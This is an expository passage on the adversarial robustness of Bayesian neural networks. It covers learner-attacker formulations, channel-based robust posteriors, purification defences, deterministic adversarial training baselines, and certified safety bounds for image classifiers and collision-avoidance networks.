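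The learner gives higher probability to weights $w$ with a low loss on the attacked data $\tilde{D}$. The attacker gives higher probability to data with a high loss, minus a penalty $c$, weighted by $a$, for moving far from the clean data. Alternately sampling $w$ and $\tilde{D}$ from these two conditional distributions is called Gibbs sampling, and it samples from a joint distribution of $w$ and $\tilde{D}$ if both conditionals come from that joint distribution.

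*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) proves that no joint distribution agrees with both the learner and the attacker. A joint distribution that agrees with the learner must have the form $e^{-L(\tilde{D}; w)}\, p(w)\, g(\tilde{D}, D)$, where $g$ does not depend on the weights $w$. But agreeing with the attacker as well requires $g \propto e^{2L(\tilde{D}; w) - a\,c(\tilde{D}, D)}$, which depends on $w$.

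An example with two possible weight settings and two possible datasets shows the conflict. The loss is 0 when the weights match the dataset and 1 when they don't, and the example omits the prior and the cost. The learner then picks the matching weights with odds of $e$ to 1, and the attacker picks the mismatched dataset with the same odds. In any joint distribution, the product of the two matching probabilities divided by the product of the two mismatched ones has a single value. The learner's rule makes this ratio $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the attacker's makes it $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so no joint distribution satisfies both. If the sampler runs anyway, matching pairs make up 73% of the samples after the learner's turns and 27% after the attacker's.

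The proof is about whether the method is Bayesian. Networks trained this way could still be robust, and the 2025 paper explicitly leaves that question open.

### The attack as a random channel

The same paper proposes a model in which the attacker does have a place in a joint distribution. An attack turns the clean input $x$ into $x'$ at random, according to a channel $p(x' \mid x, w)$ that may depend on the weights, since the attacker may know them. The label then depends on $x'$. Averaging over the unseen attack gives a new likelihood and with it a "robust posterior":

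$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_i, w)}\big[p(y_i \mid x', w)\big].$$

This method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst attack within the radius, the prior is flat, and one keeps only the most probable weights.

The logarithm of an expectation is awkward to estimate from samples, so the researchers use Jensen's inequality and maximise a lower bound:

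$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Big[\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x', w)\big]\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big].$$

They present the bound as a convenience, but it probably also makes the network more robust than exact inference would. The exact likelihood uses the loss of the average prediction over possible attacks, while the bound uses the average loss, the same distinction that arises with sampled networks. Among equally likely attacks, the exact likelihood therefore gives most weight to those that fail, while the bound weights them all equally. A model that assumes a random attacker can tolerate a perturbation that works half the time, but a real attacker would choose that perturbation.

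The main experiment used a small convolutional BNN trained with mean-field VI on MNIST. The attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2, or 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly, and PGD took 50 steps.

| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training, one step | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Channel, one-step attack plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 |
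| Channel, mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 |
| Channel, learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Offline purification | 87% | 80% | 77% | 10.18 |
| Online purification | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 |

*Accuracy and average loss on MNIST, from *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. The three channel networks trained on half attacked and half unattacked or merely noisy images, or close to it.*

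The training mixture is less varied than the main text's description, which includes PGD and other strong attacks. According to the supplement, 40% of the training images have only random noise, and the rest come from a one-step attack of radius 1 with one of three losses. Notably, training that took so little compute still gave 70% accuracy against a 50-step attack at twice the radius.

The comparison with adversarial training is much less informative. The baseline trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues, who established the method, used multi-step PGD. The baseline also seems to have trained badly. Its clean accuracy was 9 points below that of the undefended network, and its average loss on clean digits was 2.82, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by giving all ten classes equal probability. Its accuracy was only 44% under a one-step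 attack, the kind it had trained on. The 56-point gap under PGD is therefore weak evidence of how the channel would compare with properly tuned adversarial training.

According to the paper, the underlying predictive model is always a BNN, and the rows differ in the attacks used for training and in how the network handles a suspicious input. The gap also does not measure the value of a posterior, because no row uses a deterministic network for comparison.

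Results on regression were mixed. For wine quality, 50-step PGD raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19, and the mixture kept it at 1.09. For California house prices, the mixture's error under PGD was 0.52, higher than the undefended network's 0.43.

### Whether the attacks reached the purifier

The two purification rows use a BNN trained only on clean images. When a suspicious input $x'$ arrives, the defence asks which clean image it might have come from. The online version predicts

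$$p(y \mid x') \approx \frac{\sum_s \sum_i p(y \mid x_i, w_s)\, p(x' \mid x_i, w_s)}{\sum_s \sum_k p(x' \mid x_k, w_s)},$$

where the $x_i$ are stored training images and the $w_s$ are posterior samples. The network never classifies $x'$ itself. It classifies the stored images, and those most likely to have produced $x'$ count for most. The offline version gives every posterior sample equal weight, while the online version favours samples that better explain $x'$.

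An attack on this defence has to differentiate the whole formula and push $x'$ towards stored images of another class. The paper calls its attacks white-box but doesn't say that they included the purification step, and the results suggest they may not have. Online purification had an accuracy of 81% to 88% under the attacks, against 89% on clean images. On the wine data its error was 1.11 without an attack and 1.07 under the one-step attack, so the attack slightly improved the predictions. Alternatively, the purifier's output may hardly depend on the input on this data, which would make it stable but not very useful. The 81% can't count as robust accuracy until somebody attacks the complete defence.

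With five posterior samples and 100 stored images, the defence also increased the time for one MNIST prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds. Its probabilities are poor too, with an average loss of 3.46 on clean digits, again worse than assigning equal probabilities to all classes. The paper attributes the purifiers' lower clean accuracy to an over-smoothed predictive distribution, but smoothing alone would not push the loss that high, so some of the mistakes must be very confident. In a test that rejected the more uncertain half of the inputs, the mixture and the learned attacker both did better than purification at every attack strength.

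### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including those of Liu and colleagues and Doan and colleagues, do not preserve proper Bayesian inference. They say these methods "subtly but improperly" change the variational objective and were evaluated only on accuracy, not uncertainty.

The first part of the objection is easy to verify for the posterior given clean data. In ordinary variational inference, the objective is a constant minus the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior, so a higher objective means a better approximation. Attacks on the inputs lower the objective further, by the amount they reduce the expected log-likelihood. Training can then improve the objective by moving $q$ away from the clean-data posterior.

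But the original posterior comes from a model that assumes nobody tampers with the inputs, and the attacks on HMC networks give little reason to approximate it more closely. The channel framework replaces that model with one that has a different likelihood and therefore its own posterior, and approximating that posterior is ordinary Bayesian inference. The framework's tests also include attacks on entropy and selective prediction, which answers the second part of the objection.

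This defence of the framework has a gap, because the framework's formal channel depends only on the input and the weights, but its attacks also use the true label. The attacked image can't depend on the label if the label is generated from that image. Suppose that a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that an attacker can lower either by 0.2. The likelihoods of the two labels are then 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. The shortfall varies with the weights, so the result is a useful training objective but not the likelihood of a probability model for labels. Attacking the label that the network predicts, as in the first stage of PGD+, would avoid this problem because the attack would depend only on $x$ and $w$.

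The distributions learned by the other methods are further from being a posterior. In Adv-BNN, the perturbation depends on the whole distribution $q$, so no single weight setting has its own likelihood. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 also has the same effect as counting every training image ten times. The information-gain penalty likewise depends on all the networks jointly. This matters when someone wants to interpret the spread of the sampled networks as uncertainty about the weights, but it doesn't make a network easier to fool.

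### Deterministic adversarial training in 2026

The deterministic baselines in these papers are weak by current standards. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained seven deterministic methods under one protocol on CIFAR-10. They used a wide residual network, a max-norm radius of 8/255 and AutoAttack, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Accepted errors |
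|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.8 |
| TRADES with perturbed weights | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 |

*Five of the seven methods with basic data augmentation, from Sournac and colleagues. The last column is the percentage of attacked images that the network accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all rejection rates.*

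TRADES trains on clean labels and penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions, and IKL-AT uses a modified form of that penalty. The third method also perturbs the weights adversarially during training. This trains the network to work across a neighbourhood of weight settings, a little like a posterior, but it produces a single network rather than a distribution over weights.

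Doan and colleagues reported the best Bayesian result, 50.2%, at a slightly larger radius. Interpolating between their radii gives about 55% at 8/255, which is within the range of the deterministic methods. The comparison is rough because their method was handicapped by the smaller VGG-16 architecture but helped by using several copies of it and by being tested with PGD on the average loss instead of the stronger AutoAttack. Their own deterministic baseline would score about 36% at 8/255, so much of the reported 20-point gain may be due to a weak baseline.

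Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, which aims to estimate uncertainty reliably without sampling weights. The network outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probabilities are $\alpha_k / S$, and a larger $S$ means more confidence in them. During training, the attacker tries to change the logarithms of the $\alpha_k$ as much as possible, and the network learns to keep them stable.

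The evidential network had the fewest accepted errors under attack. These errors have to be measured separately from accuracy, because a more accurate method can accept more of them. TRADES, for example, was more accurate than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack but accepted more errors. With a different augmentation, TRADES with perturbed weights classified 52% of attacked images correctly, but it could answer only 26% of them while keeping at most 5% of its answers wrong. These evaluations used attacks on the label, so they don't show how well the evidential network's uncertainty would withstand an attack like PGD+.

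The benchmark contains no BNN. Sournac and colleagues mention Bayesian approximations and ensembles only as alternatives that can improve uncertainty but need several passes through the network for each prediction. To test what the posterior adds, a study could compare a BNN with an ensemble of deterministic networks of the same total size, use multi-step adversarial training for both, and attack the loss of each one's average prediction, but none of these studies did this.

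## Certified bounds for Bayesian networks

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the network's prediction for an image, so it doesn't depend on the choice of gradient, step size or number of posterior samples. The share of images with a certificate is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the share that survive the best known attack is an upper limit. An image without a certificate may still be safe, since practical proofs use pessimistic approximations.

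### Safe networks and safe averages

Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker can reach, such as all images within $\epsilon$ of a clean one, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied probabilistic robustness, the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on the whole region:

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Pr_{w}\big(f^w(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\big).$$

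*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added decision robustness, which a BNN has if its averaged prediction (the predictive mean) leads to an acceptable decision at every point in $T$. Robust accuracy measures how many images get the correct label at every point in $T$.

A Bayesian network can have low probabilistic robustness and still have decision robustness. In the earlier model with two weights, the score is $3 + w_2 x_2$ for an example with $x_1 = 1$. If the attacker can choose any $x_2$ between −10 and 10, a sampled network is safe only if $|w_2| < 0.3$, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.24. Yet the averaged probability of the correct class stays above one half however far the attacker moves $x_2$.

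High probabilistic robustness doesn't guarantee decision robustness either. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 everywhere in $T$, while the other 10% are certain of the wrong class at one point. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, but the predictive mean for the true class at that point is 0.46, so the BNN gets the label wrong.

A stricter safe set connects the two properties. If $S$ contains only outputs that give the true class a probability above $a$, Markov's inequality implies that the predictive mean for that class is at least $a P_{\text{safe}}$ throughout $T$. With $a = 0.75$ and $P_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$, this bound is 0.525, which is enough to guarantee a correct prediction with two classes. Wicker and colleagues state the inequality for any network output, but it can fail when outputs can be negative, as logits can. If the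 output is 1 in 90% of the networks and −100 in the rest, its mean is −9.1.

### Adding up boxes of safe weights

Checking even one deterministic network against every input in $T$ is NP-complete, so Wicker and colleagues compute bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ instead. They sample a weight vector from the posterior and build a box around it that lets each weight vary within an interval. They then calculate a range that must contain the output for every input in $T$ and every weight setting in the box. If this range lies inside $S$, the whole box is safe and they keep it. The posterior mass of the kept boxes, with any overlap counted once, is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

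The simplest way to calculate the output range is interval bound propagation. The product of a weight and an input takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of their intervals, so only four products need to be compared. Adding these limits over all of a hidden unit's inputs, along with the bias interval, gives an interval for the unit's total. The activation function is usually increasing, so applying it to both ends gives the interval for the next layer's input.

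For example, let $f = wx$, where $w$ has the posterior $N(1, 0.3^2)$, $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and an output is safe if it is above 0.5. A weight is safe if $0.9w > 0.5$, so the exact probability of a safe weight is $\Pr(w > 0.556) = 0.93$. The box $[0.556, 1.444]$, centred on the posterior mean, contains 86% of the posterior. Its four corner products are 0.5004, 0.61, 1.30 and 1.59, all above 0.5, so the box is safe. It leaves out the safe weights above 1.444, which hold the other 7% of the probability. A second box from 1.444 to 2.4 would include nearly all of them.

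For decision robustness, the boxes don't have to be safe. Wicker and colleagues find a lower limit on the true class's probability in each box, weight it by the box's posterior mass, and assume a probability of zero for the rest of the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)] \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i) \min_{x' \in T,\; w \in J_i} p(y \mid x', w) \quad \text{for every } x \in T,$$

where $P(J_i)$ is the mass of box $J_i$. If $wx$ in the example is the score of a two-class network, every weight in the box gives the positive class a probability of at least 0.62. The bound is $0.86 \times 0.62 \approx 0.54$, which certifies the label, although the lowest true value of the predictive mean is about 0.71.

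Interval propagation gives loose bounds because it treats quantities as independent even when they come from the same input. If two hidden units both compute $x$ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, interval propagation can only place it between −0.2 and 0.2. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input and weights instead of constants. In Wicker and colleagues' tests, it took about five times as long as interval propagation.

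The decision bound has another weakness that matters for BNNs in particular. It minimises over the inputs separately for each box, which in effect lets the attacker give each sampled network a different input. Suppose two samples from the two-weight model have $w_2 = 2$ and $w_2 = -2$, and $x_2$ can range from −2 to 2. Each network's worst input reduces its probability for the correct class to 0.27, so the bound is 0.27. But an attacker has to use the same input for both networks, and the lowest average probability that any input produces is 0.63. If a BNN's robustness came from cancellation between samples, as in the theorem for infinitely wide networks, the bound would not account for it.

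### Training with interval bounds

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, put interval bounds into the likelihood during training. In their main experiments, the likelihood of a label is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, p(y \mid x, w) + \tfrac{3}{4} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x + \delta, w).$$

They replace the minimum with a lower bound. For each sampled network, they propagate the input region through the layers, then give the true class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest. The result is differentiable, so it works with both HMC and variational methods. However, Feng and colleagues' objection that a modified likelihood no longer approximates the original posterior also applies.

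One way to certify a trained BNN is to fix a set of posterior samples and bound each sample's outputs over a region of perturbed inputs. The lower bounds for the true class are then averaged across samples, as are the upper bounds for each other class. If the true class's average lower bound exceeds every other class's average upper bound, no perturbation in the region can change the predicted label. This proof applies only if the BNN always predicts with those samples. If it draws new ones for each prediction, the guarantee becomes statistical.

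The MNIST experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and a perturbation radius of 0.1. With the standard likelihood, none of the five inference methods, including HMC, produced a certificate for any image. Training on images perturbed by PGD raised accuracy under PGD to about 80%, but the certified share stayed at 0%. With interval bounds in the likelihood, accuracy under PGD was similar and the certified share rose to as much as 75%. The best method was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that gradient descent passes through. The highest certified shares on the other datasets were 73% on FashionMNIST, also at a radius of 0.1, and 50% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255, where clean accuracy was only about 60%.

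The networks trained with PGD could still be robust despite their score of 0%. Training with interval bounds also favours weights that make those bounds tight, so some of the gain comes from robustness being easier to prove. To reduce this effect, Wicker and colleagues measured the average certified radius with linear bounds, and training with intervals still roughly doubled it. They did not train a deterministic network in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the posterior contributes to the certificates.

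The certificates are more reliable than the accuracy measured under attack. Coding errors in the attack gave an HMC network 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST instead of about 6%, but the interval calculation does not use the attack, so these errors give no reason to doubt the certificates. Feng and colleagues, who found the errors, do not say which likelihood the network was trained with. It was probably the standard likelihood, because a correct attack cannot reduce accuracy below the certified share, so a network with about 6% accuracy can have certificates for at most about 6% of the images.

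### Certificates for the whole posterior

The boxes must contain most of the posterior's mass to cover the whole posterior rather than a fixed set of samples, and this gets harder with every additional weight. An interval of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 98.8% of one Gaussian weight's distribution, but a box of that width for $n$ independent weights contains only $0.988^n$ of the posterior.

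A fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units has 269,322 weights and biases. A single box that contains 90% of the posterior over them has to extend about 5.1 standard deviations from each one's mean. Interval propagation can prove such a box safe only if the posterior is very narrow, so the method works best on BNNs that are nearly deterministic.

For a VI network of this size, Wicker and colleagues certified a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. The radius was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. For networks with one hidden layer, they used a radius of 0.025.

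Problems with few inputs are easier to certify. Wicker and colleagues also trained a BNN with four inputs and 512 hidden units to advise a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They checked four safety properties, such as whether the BNN advises a descent throughout a given set of encounters. The lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999, and computing each one with interval propagation took between 26 and 136 seconds.

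In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the method to upper bounds, which can prove that a BNN is unsafe. They applied it to a system of 40 collision-avoidance BNNs with 125 hidden units each, dividing the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. They reported a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for about 21%. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not certified as safe. Computing both bounds took about half a second per region for VI and 0.07 seconds for HMC. HMC is faster because each box shrinks to a single sampled weight vector, which also means the guarantee again covers only those samples.

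The image classifiers in the 2023 work were VI networks trained with the interval likelihood. For an MNIST network with 128 hidden units, the average lower bound on the true class's probability stayed above 0.5 up to a radius of 0.075, and computing the bound took 25 seconds per image. A convolutional network with 471,000 parameters distinguished two German traffic signs in colour photographs. Wicker and colleagues certified 53.8% of 250 test images at radius 2/255, in about 34 seconds each. Training with the interval likelihood lowered this network's clean accuracy from 98% to 72%, but without it they could not certify any images.

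They also certified the MNIST network's uncertainty on pictures of clothing, reporting that no perturbation up to 0.06 could raise any class's probability above 0.4. Such a bound would rule out the overconfidence attacks that defeated other BNNs on unfamiliar images.

However, the reported settings cannot produce these VI results. The MNIST network has 101,770 weights and biases, and the calculation used five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations from a sampled weight vector. Under the formula for independent Gaussian weights, each box contains at most about $10^{-552}$ of the posterior, so the lower bound on any class's probability should be practically zero. For the collision-avoidance networks, with about 5,000 parameters, the limit is about $10^{-27}$ per box, yet the reported bounds exceed 0.98. Either the boxes were much wider than stated or their mass was calculated differently.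 Until this is resolved, the VI figures are weak evidence of a guarantee for the whole posterior. The problem does not affect the HMC results or the 2021 certificates, which use fixed samples.

### Tighter bounds

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that boxes of a fixed size can give very small bounds in high dimensions. They instead grow each box until the proof fails. In the one-weight example, a box that starts at $w = 1$ and grows by 0.15 on each side at every step stops at $[0.7, 1.3]$, because the next box would include 0.55, and $0.55 \times 0.9 = 0.495$ is unsafe. The probability mass inside the box rises from 38% at the first step, $[0.85, 1.15]$, to 68%.

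Their second algorithm uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that do not reduce the margin. In the example, a larger $w$ always makes the output safer, so the upper edge can keep moving after the lower edge has stopped. The resulting box, $[0.556, 2]$, contains the full 93%. Batten and colleagues proved that their bounds are tighter than those from fixed boxes, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the improvement was up to 40%.

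*BNN-DP* (2023) instead describes a way to bound the mean prediction without searching for boxes, by averaging over the uncertain weights one layer at a time. On a one-dimensional regression task, it gave tighter bounds than a competing method that assumes the worst combination of weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the competing method could only place the output between −1.68 and 0.59, even when it considered only weights within one standard deviation of their means. Extending the cut-off to three standard deviations widened the range to −7.07 to 9.31. Bounding the average directly could in principle also account for cancellation between the networks, because they all receive the same input.

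If a small chance of error is acceptable, sampling avoids the problem of high dimensions. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to estimate probabilistic robustness by sampling networks and analysing each with tools for deterministic networks. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 samples are enough to estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many weights the network has. The main difficulty is then verifying each sampled network.

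### Certified radii and attack radii

| Network | Certified radius | Images certified | Customary attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers, ordinary VI | 0.001 | over half, with $P_{\text{safe}} > 0.9$ | 0.3 |
| MNIST, trained with interval bounds | 0.1 | up to 75% | 0.3 |
| FashionMNIST, trained with interval bounds | 0.1 | up to 73% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with interval bounds | 1/255 | up to 50% | 8/255 |

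*Certified results from Wicker and colleagues (2020 and 2021) and attack radii from Feng and colleagues. The last three rows are for fixed sets of posterior samples.*

Feng and colleagues remark that certified guarantees apply only to much smaller perturbations than standard attacks use. This is true for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the radii in the table are at most a third and an eighth of the customary ones, respectively, but not for FashionMNIST, where the radii are the same. On FashionMNIST, training with interval bounds gave certificates for up to 73% of the images at a radius where PGD reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained BNNs to less than 7%.
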